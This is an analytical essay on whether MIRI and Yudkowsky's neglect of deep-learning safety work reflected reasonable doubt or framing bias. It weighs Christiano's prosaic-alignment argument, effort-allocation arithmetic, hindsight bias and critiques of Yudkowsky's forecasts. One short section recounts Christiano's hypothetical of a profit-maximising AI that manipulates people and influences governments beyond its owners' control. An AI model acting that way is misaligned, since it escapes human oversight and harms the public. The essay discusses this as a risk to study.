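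Taylor and colleagues at MIRI wanted strong guarantees, such as "After a certain period, the system makes zero significant mistakes." They retold a parable about an army neural network trained to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. All the photographs of Soviet tanks were taken on a sunny day and all those of American tanks on a cloudy day, so the network learned to recognise the weather. They wanted a system that would notice this ambiguity and ask for clarification.

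One existing method did this by keeping every rule that fits the examples so far. "Sunny means Soviet" and "this shape means Soviet" both fit the army's photographs. If the system then sees a Soviet tank under clouds, the two rules give different answers, so it asks a person and drops whichever rule was wrong. In the simplest version, where the person's answers are always right and one of the *N* rules on the list is correct, every question eliminates at least one rule, so the system asks at most *N* − 1 questions and never makes a mistake.

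With 1,000 rules, this means at most 999 questions. But a network with only 100 two-valued weights could represent up to 2^100 rules, or about 10^30, and AlexNet had 60 million weights. Taylor acknowledged that the method worked only for very simple sets of rules, and that in reality the correct rule might not be on the list. She had some early results on weakening the requirement that it be there. MIRI was looking for a standard of proof that nobody knew how to apply to deep networks, even when it assumed that AGI would resemble deep learning.

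The leading researchers on this agenda left MIRI in 2017, and it did little further work on the topics. In a 2018 interview with the writer Sam Harris, Yudkowsky said he doubted that the methods then used to make AI systems work would "scale to general intelligence". In context, this is better evidence that he worried about control than that he had a low opinion of neural networks, though on its own it sounds like a prediction that deep learning will fall short. He went on to compare training with natural selection, which favoured people who left more descendants and produced people who care about many other things. In that comparison, a blind process does create general intelligence, but the resulting minds don't want what the process selected for.

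In MIRI's research update of November 2018, Soares described its plans to look for an alternative to training AI by gradually adjusting weights. He wanted new foundations that would make AI transparent and easier to align from the start, and said that MIRI was not trying to beat machine learning on speed or efficiency. MIRI was therefore already giving ease of alignment as its reason before GPT-2. One critic later replied that preferring a safer approach doesn't help much if only deep learning ever had a chance of working. At the end of 2020 MIRI announced that the effort had largely failed. It had kept most of the research private, so outsiders can't judge how close it came to succeeding.

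### A recollection that its author withdrew

The widely repeated claim that Yudkowsky still favoured symbolic AI in about 2016 rests on one forum user's memory of a Facebook discussion. In the comments on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, she wrote that in 2015 or 2016 he had said deep learning was not the "royal road to AGI" and that symbolic AI was more likely to lead to it. Elsewhere she dated the exchange to around 2017. The person who asked about Yudkowsky on LessWrong in 2023 described what seems to be the same discussion, but remembered the part about symbolic AI "less clearly", a caveat that later versions of the claim left out.

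When another user cited Yudkowsky's remark about a computer the size of the moon, she at first stood by her account and suggested that he might have changed his mind after 2008. In January 2026, she found the old Facebook comments and added notes to her posts saying that she had misremembered important details of exchanges with Yudkowsky and Bensinger between about 2016 and 2018. She asked readers to treat her recollections as unreliable.

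Yudkowsky's post about AlphaGo independently supports her memory that he took deep learning's progress seriously but didn't think it was the route to AGI. Nothing he published supports what she remembered about symbolic AI. People should therefore stop repeating the story that MIRI backed symbolic AI against neural networks. *Artificial Addition* is better evidence for the critics' case.

### What Yudkowsky conceded later

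In a conversation that MIRI published in 2021, the AI researcher Richard Ngo asked Yudkowsky whether he had predicted, between about 2008 and 2015, what AI would be able to do before AGI. Yudkowsky replied that no particular predictions came to mind, and that he didn't think he should expect to know this. He credited Amodei with something like an advance prediction about language models.

He still didn't believe that anyone could reach human-level performance just by enlarging GPT to 3 × 10¹⁴ weights, about 1,700 times as many as GPT-3 had, and training it on 10¹³ samples. Developers have since trained on more text than that, but their networks were much smaller and received a good deal of additional training, so nobody has run the experiment he described.

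In March 2023 Yudkowsky told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he used to say stacking more layers of transformers would not get all the way to AGI, and that GPT-4 had gone past where he thought the approach would lead. Fridman asked whether his intuition had been wrong, and he said yes. He was giving up the belief that scaling one particular design would stop short of what GPT-4 could do. That belief was much more common than the views in his blog posts of 2007 and 2008, and his admission did not concern those posts, since Google's researchers introduced the transformer only in 2017.

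He didn't concede that scaling would be enough. In a TED talk a few weeks later, he guessed that something smarter than humanity would arrive after "zero to two more breakthroughs the size of transformers".

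## How much safety work a small chance of success would have justified

A researcher who thinks deep learning will probably fall short of AGI still has to decide how much safety work to do in case it doesn't. That depends on how likely she thinks success is and how much her work would help if it happened.

Paul Christiano, a long-time MIRI collaborator who was by then at OpenAI, made this argument in *Prosaic AI Alignment*, a November 2016 essay. He used "prosaic AGI" to mean general AI that people build without any qualitatively new ideas about how intelligence works. Deep learning on a much larger scale was the obvious candidate. He thought aligning such systems should probably be the largest focus of alignment research.

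### Christiano's argument

Christiano expected developers to train a prosaic AGI by reinforcement learning, using a reward that a computer can easily calculate, such as profit. He imagined software that runs a company and becomes extremely good at making money. It might sell cheaper goods, but it might also manipulate people and influence governments, and the shareholders would benefit only as long as they could control it. Developers could agree to keep such systems weak, but anyone who broke the agreement would gain an advantage. Christiano thought the world would probably cope, but he considered the risk of disaster far too high.

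Alex Turner (TurnTrout) later suggested in a comment under the essay that well-chosen rewards might produce a mind that carries out human wishes. Christiano replied that nobody knew how to choose such rewards.

He put the chance of prosaic AGI above 10%. He knew of no convincing argument against it, and thirty years of research had shown that learning algorithms with plenty of data and computing power could compete surprisingly well with methods that require people to understand how to think. His estimate was a judgement rather than a calculation, but it wasn't a bold one, since the simple base rates worked out earlier ran from about 7% to 20% even though they ignore deep learning's successes.

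Many people thought it was too early to work on the safety of machines that nobody had designed yet. Christiano answered that if AGI turned out to be prosaic, researchers already knew roughly what it would look like, and the missing details hardly affected the existing proposals for alignment. He also argued that knowing the design in advance would multiply the expected value of the first hour of safety work by at most 1 ÷ (the probability of the most likely design). For example, there might be three possible designs, with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, that each need completely different safety work. An hour spent on the most likely design would then have a 50% chance of being useful, so knowing the right design would only double its expected value.

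Christiano expected some of the work to be useful even if prosaic AGI never arrived, because other kinds of AGI would probably use many of the same techniques. He also guessed that an hour of alignment work was perhaps ten times as important if AI came within 15 years as if it came later, and he thought prosaic AGI was much more likely if AI came early.

### Why work on early scenarios is worth more

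The factor of ten comes from diminishing returns. If AI arrives early, few people will have had time to work on its safety, so each hour of work makes a bigger difference. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt 2015), from the Future of Humanity Institute, had already given a formula for this idea.

When nobody knows how hard a problem is, it might be about as likely to need between 10 and 100 years of one person's work as between 100 and 1,000. If so, going from 10 years of work to 100 raises the chance of success as much as going from 100 to 1,000, which takes ten times as much extra work. The chance of success then rises with the logarithm of the total effort *x*, and a little more effort raises it in proportion to 1/*x*. If a problem will eventually receive ten times as much work, an extra hour on it adds a tenth as much to the chance of success.

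Cotton-Barratt compared AI arriving within 20 years with AI arriving 20 to 70 years away. He collected estimates of three ratios from researchers at the institute:

- Early AI was 0.22 times as likely as later AI (the median of eight estimates).
- Present work was 1.5 times as relevant to early AI as to later AI (the median of five).
- Later AI would receive 10 times as much safety work in total (also the median of five).

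Multiplying these gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so extra work on early AI was about three times as valuable as extra work on later AI, even though early AI was much less likely. But the estimates of the last ratio ranged from 1.4 to 30. In a second model, where work done now attracts more people to the same problem later, work on later AI was about one and a half times as valuable as work on early AI. Cotton-Barratt concluded that neither problem was many times more important than the other, and that the field might be neglecting early AI.

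He also suggested that one reason for the neglect was that people hate to look silly, and anyone who spent twenty years preparing for early AI would probably seem to have wasted that time. His report was not about deep learning, but it shows that people close to MIRI had the main part of the argument in Christiano's essay a year before it appeared.

### A worked example

Neither author calculated how much of the field's effort should have gone to deep learning. We can do so by giving each scenario a weight:

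weight = probability × value of work × tractability.

Tractability here means how much the chance of solving the safety problem rises each time total effort doubles. It does not depend on how fast researchers work. If everyone working on deep learning took five times as long to do everything, each doubling would still raise that chance by the same amount, and the best division of effort would not change.

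Let *A* be the weight for deep learning, *B* the weight for all other kinds of AGI, and *x* the share of effort that goes to deep learning. If returns are logarithmic, the total value is

*A* · log *x* + *B* · log(1 − *x*).

At the best division, the last hour spent on each scenario must be worth the same, since otherwise we could do better by moving an hour from one to the other. The last hour is worth *A*/*x* on deep learning and *B*/(1 − *x*) on the alternatives. Setting these equal gives

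*x* = *A* / (*A* + *B*),

so we should divide effort in proportion to the weights.

Suppose the chance of prosaic AGI is 10%, safety work on it is worth ten times as much as other safety work because prosaic AGI would come early, and both kinds of work are equally tractable. Multiplying probability, value and tractability gives weights of 0.1 × 10 × 1 = 1 for deep learning and 0.9 × 1 × 1 = 0.9 for everything else. Deep learning should therefore get 1 ÷ 1.9, or about 53%, of the effort. In the table, the tenfold value stays fixed and the other two figures vary.

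| Chance of prosaic AGI | Tractability compared with other kinds | Weights (deep learning, others) | Deep learning's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Equal | 1 and 0.9 | 53% |
| 2% | Equal | 0.2 and 0.98 | 17% |
| 10% | One-fifth | 0.2 and 0.9 | 18% |
| 2% | One-fifth | 0.04 and 0.98 | 4% |
| 0.1% | Equal | 0.01 and 0.999 | 1% |
| 10% | One-hundredth | 0.01 and 0.9 | 1% |

Moderate doubt about deep learning was therefore not enough to justify ignoring it. Someone who gave it only a 2% chance of leading to general AI should still have wanted about a sixth of the field's effort to go to deep learning. If her only reason for wanting a smaller share was doubt about deep learning's abilities, she would have had to put the chance at about 0.1% to justify a share of 1%. Nothing in the critiques or surveys of the period supports a figure that low.

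The formula treats doubt about tractability in the same way, on top of any doubt about ability. Together, two fairly ordinary doubts reduce the share to 4%. Someone who thought the safety problem was nearly hopeless could reach 1% while agreeing with Christiano about everything else.

The example assumes that prosaic AGI would come early and all other kinds late, which Christiano didn't claim. If prosaic AGI were as likely to come within 15 years as later, the average value of work on it would be 5.5 instead of 10, and its share would fall from 53% to 38%. If, in addition, the other kinds had a 10% chance of coming early, the share would fall to 24%, which is less than half the original figure but still substantial.

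Work on one kind of AGI may also help with another. If each hour on deep learning also did as much good as 12 minutes on the other kinds, as Christiano might have hoped, the 53% would rise to 66%. MIRI could reasonably have claimed instead that its theory would help with deep learning, since it meant the theory to apply to any design. If each hour of theory also did as much good as 12 minutes on deep learning, with no benefit in the other direction, the 53% would fall to 41%. The 17% and 18% would fall to zero, because the theory would already be giving deep learning more help than its small weight justified.

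This is a real defence of a researcher who gave deep learning a 2% chance and did no work on it, but it depends on the theory being useful for trained networks. MIRI's theory was hard to apply to them.

Logarithmic returns also can't hold for the first few hours of work, because they would make the first hour infinitely valuable. Under the simple rule, doing nothing is therefore never the best choice, so we shouldn't rely on the rule to distinguish 1% from zero.

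### Could anyone align a prosaic AGI?

MIRI thought the tractability was very low. Its executive director, Nate Soares, explained why in a fundraising post in October 2016, a month before Christiano's essay. He wrote that among all possible designs for AI systems smarter than people, the ones anyone could align were "a small and narrow target". He thought developers were unlikely to hit it without a fairly principled understanding of how their systems reasoned, which the machine learning of the time didn't provide. In his view, the most important thing an additional alignment researcher could do was to help make sure that the first general AI had a design people could align.

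Soares said in a footnote that he hadn't yet argued for one important part of this view, the claim that people need a good model of how a system thinks to use it safely. He planned to write more about it.

In a public question session that MIRI (2016) held the same month, Soares said he and Christiano disagreed about how hard it would be to align an AI system without a correct theory of how it does its abstract reasoning. Both thought this disagreement was one of the main reasons they had chosen different projects. MIRI was therefore giving this reason two years before its 2018 research update.

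Jessica Taylor, who led MIRI's machine learning agenda, later traced the disagreement to different intuitions, and she checked her account of MIRI's side with Soares. A neural network trained to guess which mathematical statements are true may guess well, but its method is hidden inside the network, so nobody has learned how to reason about unproved statements. By contrast, we can explain the moves of a chess program that looks ahead and assumes its opponent will always choose the best reply, because a careful person could follow the same reasoning. MIRI's side wanted that kind of explanation for general AI and was suspicious of any safety claim that lacked one.

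As Taylor understood him, Christiano suspected that good reasoning might be as messy as biology and have no simple theory. He took the success of deep learning to suggest that the best way for machines to get good rules of reasoning is to learn them. He also thought that safety researchers were unlikely to invent a better kind of AI, because they were a tiny fraction of all AI researchers. He thought they should instead take whatever methods worked best and look for ways to direct them toward what people want. Taylor found the intuitions on both sides at least somewhat compelling and was somewhat optimistic about Christiano's approach.

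Each side relied on something very hard to establish. Christiano pointed out that to show a problem has no solution, you must rule out every solution anyone might think of, and he thought the arguments against aligning prosaic AGI fell far short of that standard. But Taylor noted a similar difficulty with Christiano's plan, since he wanted a way to align whatever powerful systems other people built, while MIRI needed to find only one good design.

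Christiano also argued that the work would be valuable even if it failed. Strong evidence that nobody could align a prosaic AGI would show that people couldn't build one first and catch up on safety later. They would have to agree not to build it, or to develop AI in some other way, and Christiano thought AI researchers would probably need such evidence before they seriously considered either.

Suppose someone in the example is 90% sure that the problem has no solution. If only a solution counts, the tractability is 0.1 and deep learning's share is 10%. If showing why there is no solution would be worth a quarter as much as finding one, and is just as achievable when there is none, the tractability becomes 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.325, and the share rises to 27%. Even without this benefit, the share falls to 1% only if the person is 99% sure that there is no solution.

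MIRI's case also depended on how tractable its alternative was, because tractability enters the formula only as a ratio between the two approaches. If aligning deep learning is five times harder than we assumed, but finding and promoting a better kind of AI is too, the share goes back to 53%. Soares did not think MIRI's chances of getting AI scientists to build easily aligned systems were "stellar", but he was comfortable putting them above 1%. To justify almost completely neglecting work on aligning neural networks, he needed to think it was far less promising than even that.

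The example treats the probability of prosaic AGI as fixed, but MIRI hoped to lower it by giving developers ideas for a more understandable kind of AI. If the work had succeeded, it would also have made that alternative safer. But MIRI had seven technical researchers on its staff and was trying to influence an entire industry.

Christiano discussed the disagreement again in a 2018 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*. He said that some sceptics doubted existing methods would go far, while others thought they might but that nobody could make them safe. He considered MIRI one of the strongest supporters of the second view. He thought MIRI probably also differed from him about what current methods could achieve, but that this difference was "a lot less stark". He had known MIRI's researchers for years and was arguing against them, so he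 had little reason to flatter them. His remark is good evidence of what they thought in 2018, but much weaker evidence of Yudkowsky's views ten years earlier.

In the interview, he also answered MIRI's comparison of training with natural selection by saying that developers, unlike evolution, can deliberately search for situations in which a system behaves badly and train it on those. He put the chance that his view would look clearly right in hindsight at 50–60%, and clearly wrong at 10–20%. Even a 20% chance of being wrong is far from the 99% confidence that would have justified ignoring deep learning.

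### What a small group could leave to others

The best division of effort for a whole field may not be the best for each group in it. One reader of Christiano's essay objected to the limit he put on the value of knowing the right design, and the two worked out that they had different cases in mind. Christiano meant a single researcher, who should concentrate on the most likely possibility, while the reader was thinking of a large group, which should spread its people over several.

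MIRI used a similar argument. Soares described its strategy as "do research that we think others won't do", and wrote that it avoided problems that universities and companies were well placed to solve. MIRI had people who were good at turning philosophical puzzles into mathematics, and it didn't need to publish papers quickly to protect anyone's career. A mathematician with those skills might achieve more on an unpopular theory than as one more person training neural networks. Funders would then be mainly responsible for the overall balance of research. Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 despite disagreeing with parts of its approach.

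However, this defence works only if others do the rest of the work and the group is a small enough part of the field. In 2016 MIRI's budget was about $1.75 million, roughly a quarter of the $6.6 million Farquhar estimated the whole field spent. If 53% of the field's effort should have gone to deep learning, everyone else would have had to put nearly three-quarters of their money into it to make up for MIRI doing none.

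The defence was weaker in 2014, when MIRI wrote its agent foundations agenda. MIRI's budget was $950,000, and Farquhar's figures imply that the whole field spent only about $1.7 million. MIRI therefore accounted for more than half of the spending, and the other groups could not have reached 53% even if they had worked only on safety in neural networks. They could have reached 17%, the share that follows from a 2% chance, but the first large efforts to study it came two years later.

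By October 2016, half of MIRI's research team had started work on the machine learning agenda. In the question session, someone asked why MIRI was doing this if it preferred work that others wouldn't do. Taylor replied that the agenda's topics were still quite neglected, and that machine learning systems were easier to think about because they were concrete. She also said that scenarios in which AGI came soon needed more attention, because less safety research would have been done by then. Christiano published the same argument a month later.

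MIRI's nominal division of its own researchers was then close to the 53% in the example. But the agenda was still based on the assumption that aligning an AGI, even one developed from current methods, would require deep new insights into intelligence, so it was not the work Christiano was recommending.

Specialisation can explain why MIRI left that work to others, but a group that specialises normally wants somebody else to do the rest, which doesn't fit well with MIRI's belief that the work was probably doomed. Christiano came closer to a specialist's attitude. He told 80,000 Hours that he was excited about MIRI doing its own kind of research, although he would have preferred its researchers to agree with him, and would have chosen different problems even if he had been doing similar work.

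## Telling reasonable doubt apart from framing bias

Ordinary doubt and a misleading theory of intelligence would both have made safety researchers sceptical of deep learning, so their scepticism is weak evidence for either. Suppose that 60% of informed people in 2016 doubted that deep learning would lead to general AI, and that 90% of people under the influence of the suspected theory would have doubted it. Both figures are invented. When we learn that a particular researcher doubted it, the odds shift towards framing by a factor of

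P(doubt | framing) ÷ P(doubt | no framing) = 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5.

If we had thought framing 50% likely, we would now think it 60% likely.

Counting more researchers doesn't help much, because they read and talked to one another. Tomasik, for example, admits to having accepted one of Yudkowsky's views largely out of respect. If ten colleagues had reached their doubts independently, their factors of 1.5 would multiply to about 58 (1.5¹⁰). A more extreme doubt would be better evidence. If only 30% of informed people thought neural networks were the wrong approach altogether, and 90% of people with the theory did, the factor would be 3.

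To do better, we need evidence that would be likely under one explanation and unlikely under the other. Four questions can provide some:

- Did the researchers give the reasons that experts gave?
- Did they change their minds as fast as other informed people after the results of 2012, 2016 and 2019?
- Was their effort in proportion to the uncertainty they expressed?
- Did people with the same evidence but a different theory of intelligence choose differently?

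### The reasons they gave

Yudkowsky's main reason for doubt, in his posts of 2007 and 2008, was that it is foolish to try to build a mind without knowing how minds work. He declined to conclude anything from neural networks' thirty years without success. Most of the published critics instead cited missing abilities, the need for enormous amounts of data, and AI's history of failed predictions. The comparison is a little unfair to him, because most of the critiques came later.

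Some older evidence is more telling. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022) reviews Yudkowsky's forecasting record and quotes his plans from the years when MIRI was still the Singularity Institute and meant to build AGI itself. In 2001 he guessed that the institute's small team would build a superhuman AI between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. In 2005 he still described a project that a few brilliant programmers might complete with the right theory, and wrote that the theory of AI was "a lot easier than the practice".

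Few experts were as hopeful about AI as Yudkowsky was in 2001. At the 2006 Dartmouth conference, 82% of those who answered thought that machines would need more than 50 years to simulate human intelligence or would never do it. People who are that pessimistic about every method have an obvious reason to be pessimistic about neural networks. Yudkowsky didn't have that reason, since he expected another method to succeed soon. His doubt about neural networks is therefore good evidence of framing bias, although it is one man's view from the early 2000s.

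Some of his colleagues did reason like the experts. Carl Shulman questioned Legg's forecast in 2009 because other well-informed people disagreed with it. MIRI's *February 2017 Newsletter* (2017), published four months before the transformer, linked to an analysis by the data scientist Sarah Constantin, who argued that deep learning had broken with earlier trends in image and speech recognition but not in strategy games or language. An informed sceptic might well have cited her analysis at the time, but the link doesn't show that MIRI relied on it.

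### How fast they changed their minds

If people think that neural networks only avoid the real problem, we would expect them to react slowly when the networks succeed. After AlexNet won in 2012, many computer vision researchers changed their methods, while MIRI's agenda and Bostrom's book, both from 2014, barely covered deep learning. MIRI and Bostrom look slow by comparison, but vision researchers could adopt the new tools without changing their opinions of general AI, so we don't know that other people's opinions changed any faster.

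MIRI reacted much more clearly to AlphaGo. *2017 Updates and Strategy* (April 2017) reported that MIRI's senior staff now thought AGI was more likely to come early, partly because of AlphaGo. According to a footnote, they were impressed that "contemporary techniques run into surprisingly few obstacles when scaled" to a game as hard as professional Go, though they did not regard AlphaGo as a large conceptual advance. They lowered their estimate of how many conceptual breakthroughs AI would need to rival people at other things, and they thought it more likely than before that AGI would resemble the machine learning of the day.

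Later that year Chollet argued that more layers and more data would bring only superficial improvements, and he gave much of the credit for AlphaGo to its hand-designed search. MIRI therefore drew a more favourable conclusion about scaling from AlphaGo than he did. MIRI's update is the best evidence against a simple framing explanation, because a group whose theory made it ignore such results would not have changed its view. The change was modest, though. On average, the researchers gave a "moderately higher" probability to AGI before 2035 than they had a year or two earlier, and they still thought it quite likely that nobody would have built it by then.

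Whether Yudkowsky was slow to change his mind after 2019 depends on whom he is compared with. Branwen and Amodei concluded from GPT-2 and GPT-3 that scaling deserved much more credit. Yudkowsky still doubted in 2021 that a vastly larger GPT would reach human level, and he admitted a mistake about transformers only after GPT-4. But judging by their answers about scaling in the 2022 survey, most researchers in language processing were no quicker than he was.

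### Whether effort matched uncertainty

Yudkowsky wrote, in a passage reprinted in MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017), that it was "hard to guess how many further insights are needed for AGI", and that people still wouldn't know after the next breakthrough. Someone this uncertain can't rule out that deep learning needs only a few more ideas, or none. By the arithmetic in the previous section, even a 2% chance of this would have justified giving deep learning about a sixth of the field's safety work, if that work was as likely to succeed as any other.

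MIRI did almost no such work before 2016, then assigned half its research team to the machine learning agenda. Its plans for 2017 suggest that this commitment was already weakening. Soares predicted the year's progress on a scale from 1 (limited) to 5 (sizable). He gave a 3 to decision theory, which was part of the agent foundations research. Making systems tolerant of errors and specifying what people value, the two categories that covered most of the machine learning agenda, each got a 1. The ratings reflected how hard the problems were and how many hours MIRI meant to spend on them. Soares had some reason for low expectations, because he had predicted a 3 in both categories for 2016 and later scored the progress as 1 and 2.

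MIRI also planned to hire engineers to test safety ideas related to machine learning, and to begin some exploratory research that it would keep private. By the end of the year, it was pursuing new directions alongside agent foundations, according to *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update* (2017). In its 2018 research update, MIRI revealed that it was looking for an alternative to training AI by gradually adjusting weights.

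MIRI decided that AGI was more likely to resemble existing machine learning, then put its new effort into something quite different. Ordinary doubt about what neural networks could do doesn't explain this, because that doubt had just weakened. Pessimism about aligning them explains it easily, and a theory that people must understand a mind before they build one would explain it too. This evidence therefore counts against shared doubt as a complete explanation, but it doesn't establish which of the other two is right.

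### The same evidence and a different theory

Paul Christiano is the most useful comparison because he worked closely with MIRI, shared its concern about AI and had seen the same results. He and MIRI both said they chose different work largely because they disagreed about whether safety requires a theory of reasoning, so MIRI's view of intelligence probably affected what it worked on.

It is less clear that this view lowered MIRI's opinion of what neural networks could do. Christiano thought that, at least by 2018, he and MIRI disagreed much less about that than about safety. But the examples of other people who disagreed with Yudkowsky about intelligence suggest that views about intelligence did affect forecasts. Cannell, who thought the brain was a general-purpose learning machine, favoured deep learning on LessWrong in 2015. Tomasik came to think more highly of existing AI programs after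 he studied cognitive science, although no new result had persuaded him.

But none of this is experimental evidence. People who already like neural networks may adopt theories that favor them, and those who expect the networks to succeed tend to take jobs where they see more of the evidence. Branwen shared Yudkowsky's worry that neural networks were opaque and unsafe, yet came to believe in scaling earlier. He says this was because he followed the research much more closely. If he is right, some of the doubt that seems to come from a theory came from reading fewer papers. Chollet also doubted deep learning on theoretical grounds, but he didn't share MIRI's theory or its fears.

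### Trusting experts about one thing but not another

MIRI's researchers were used to disagreeing with experts, so it is odd to explain their doubts about deep learning by pointing to experts' doubts. Critics call this selective deference. In the same February 2017 newsletter, for example, MIRI quoted a report by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US Department of Defense. The report called claims of an existential threat from AI "at best uninformed" and found no sign of a revolution in AGI. MIRI obviously rejected the judgement about the threat. If it had accepted the one about AGI because experts had made it, it would have needed to explain why they deserved trust on only one of the two subjects.

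In fact it doesn't seem to have accepted either, since two months later it announced that AGI might come sooner than it had thought. Yudkowsky was also independent of expert opinion on other subjects. A commenter under Garfinkel's essay pointed out that he had called the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics "an obvious fact", although physicists disagree about it. (Many worlds is the view that every possible outcome of a quantum event occurs, in separate branches of reality.) Several people replied that he was probably right. Whether or not he was, he was willing to overrule physicists about physics, so he is unlikely to have doubted neural networks just because computer scientists did.

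One reply is that trusting experts selectively can be sensible, because researchers who know today's networks well have no practice in predicting the long-term effects of superhuman machines. Branwen recalled under the same essay that many AI researchers in the 1990s assumed an intelligent machine would be kind, and he had a very low opinion of their views on the subject. This justifies ignoring them about risk, but not trusting them about whether deep learning would eventually lead to AGI, because they had no practice in predicting that either.

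A better reply is that safety researchers didn't need to defer to the experts, because they could have looked at the same feeble results in 2008 and drawn the same conclusion themselves, as Branwen says he did. Expert opinion would then be a sign that the results really did look discouraging, rather than the cause of the researchers' doubt. This reply answers the charge for 2008. For later years, it works only if the researchers kept up with the results, and Branwen's account implies that most people on LessWrong didn't.

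The charge also doesn't show whether the doubt was defensible. Expert opinion, like the mechanic's unopened report on the green car, can justify MIRI's doubt even if nobody at MIRI gave that opinion any weight.

### Knowing how it turned out

Anyone who judges these researchers today knows that deep learning succeeded, which makes its success look more predictable than it was. In *Hindsight Bias*, Roese and Vohs (2012) describe the problem as an inability to recapture the uncertainty people felt before an event. They count more than 800 scholarly papers on it.

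*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes the classic experiment. Fischhoff gave 100 students in Jerusalem a short account of a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. One group of 20 read only the account. Each of the other groups also read a final sentence saying that one of the outcomes had happened, which was false for three of the groups.

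| Outcome | Average probability from students told nothing | Average from students told that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory (the true outcome) | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Across Fischhoff's events, telling students that an outcome had happened raised the probability they gave it by an average of 10.8 percentage points and roughly doubled its odds. That is a larger shift than the factor of 1.5 in the calculation about doubt. When he told other students to answer as if they didn't know what had happened, the average rise was still 9.2 points. When he asked students to guess the answers of others who had not known the outcome, the rise was 8.7 points. This task is close to what we do when we ask what a researcher should have believed in 2016.

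The outcome also changed which facts seemed important. The account mentioned that the British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who believed the British had won rated this fact's relevance at 5.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.3 for students who weren't told the outcome and 4.1 for those who believed the Gurkhas had won.

We should be careful with the exact numbers, because FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of repeated experiments, lists one successful replication, with 890 people, and two failures, from 2024 and 2025. But if the effect is real, it is hard to avoid. According to the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, psychologists explained such biases to people and encouraged them to compensate, but the people couldn't. Yudkowsky knew the Gurkha experiment, which he retold in his post *Hindsight bias*.

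Hindsight makes the clues of 2017 stand out, which is unfair to MIRI. Baidu's straight lines and the transformer paper now look like clear signs of what was coming. If progress had stopped at GPT-1, people would probably remember the SCAN experiments and Irpan's complaints as the obvious warnings, and would cite the slope Baidu found for predicting words as proof that scaling was hopeless.

Hindsight can also make MIRI look better than it should. We now know that trained networks are both powerful and hard to understand, so Yudkowsky's early remarks about opacity seem more central to his thinking than they may have been. Hindsight distorts memory too. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and a colleague asked people to estimate the chances of various events, such as a meeting with Mao. Afterwards, the same people remembered giving higher probabilities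 than they had to the events they believed had happened. Someone who now recalls always having thought that neural networks could work may be making the same mistake honestly, so documents from the time deserve more weight than such recollections.

It is legitimate to adjust our estimates somewhat in hindsight. Suppose we think it equally plausible that the evidence of 2016 supported a 10% or a 50% chance that deep learning would succeed. Its success was five times as likely if 50% was right, so we should now favor that figure by five to one. Our average estimate of the chance then rises from 30% to about 43%. A very low estimate now looks worse than it did, but success still looks far from inevitable.

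### Yudkowsky's forecasting record

Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, wrote his 2022 essay after Yudkowsky had announced that humanity was almost certain to die from AI. He argued that readers should give Yudkowsky's estimates of the risk no more weight than those of other clever people who had thought about it for a long time, because Yudkowsky had a habit of making dramatic predictions with too much confidence.

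The plans for building AGI were one of Garfinkel's examples. Another was an essay Yudkowsky last revised in 1999, when he was about 20. In it, he guessed that nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and feared that someone would use it to destroy the world. Garfinkel also criticised the scenario Yudkowsky presented in his 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, in which a small team in a basement finds a few deep insights and builds an AI that can rapidly improve itself. Hanson had put more emphasis on computing power and accumulated knowledge, and Garfinkel thought Hanson's view was closer to what happened.

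Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, strongly objected to the choice of examples. He said that the two clearest failures came from a period Yudkowsky had long since disowned, and that citing them was like judging someone by his school essays. Yudkowsky had also called his dates for AGI "only a guess". Most of the other examples were disputes in which Habryka thought Yudkowsky was right. Habryka was confident that he could write a more damaging essay of the same kind about any other leading figure in effective altruism, the charitable movement that many of the essay's readers belonged to.

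This is a serious objection to using the list as a measure of accuracy. Someone who made 60 bold predictions and got 80% of them right would still leave a critic 12 mistakes to choose from. Garfinkel had warned readers that the examples were cherry-picked. He later admitted that he should have explained how he chose them, which was largely by writing down what came to mind after reading a lot of old material. He also admitted that he had not done enough to support his conclusion about deference. But he rejected the comparison with school essays, because few teenagers found an organisation and spend years of their lives on such a belief.

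Richard Ngo made a different objection. He thought Yudkowsky was probably overconfident, but that anyone exploring a new subject will have a mixed record, and that people with cleaner records had often avoided making large claims. He thought readers should look to Yudkowsky for ideas to take seriously, not for exact probabilities. He added that hindsight makes it hard to appreciate how badly most of us would have done at inventing the arguments for AI risk. Garfinkel agreed that Yudkowsky was unusually original, but replied that this did not make him reliable. Both can be right, because Ngo was thinking mainly about what to investigate and Garfinkel about how worried to be.

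Branwen disputed the verdict on the debate. He thought modern AI was much closer to Yudkowsky's view than to Hanson's, because it uses simple, general designs that fit in a few dozen lines of code and have replaced whole fields of specialised methods. Garfinkel conceded that Hanson had been too fond of systems with many separate modules and had praised a project to enter common-sense knowledge by hand, which now looks like a dead end. He still thought Hanson had been closer to right than Yudkowsky about the importance of computing power and data.

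Even a fair score for all of Yudkowsky's predictions would not explain why he doubted neural networks, because people can be overconfident with or without a misleading theory. The old documents are more useful as evidence of what he believed. How they were selected matters less for that purpose, because one authentic plan is enough to show that in 2001 he expected to build AGI from a theory.

Branwen and Garfinkel also disagreed in the discussion about Yudkowsky's reasons. Branwen argued, as he did again in 2023, that Yudkowsky objected to neural networks on safety grounds. Garfinkel had the impression that Yudkowsky also thought logical and probabilistic methods were more powerful and more likely to lead to AGI soon. He admitted he might be wrong and asked for links to the old writing. The plans Garfinkel had already quoted support him on one point, because they show that Yudkowsky's preferred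 approach was expected to be fast as well as safe.

### When experts held the same theory

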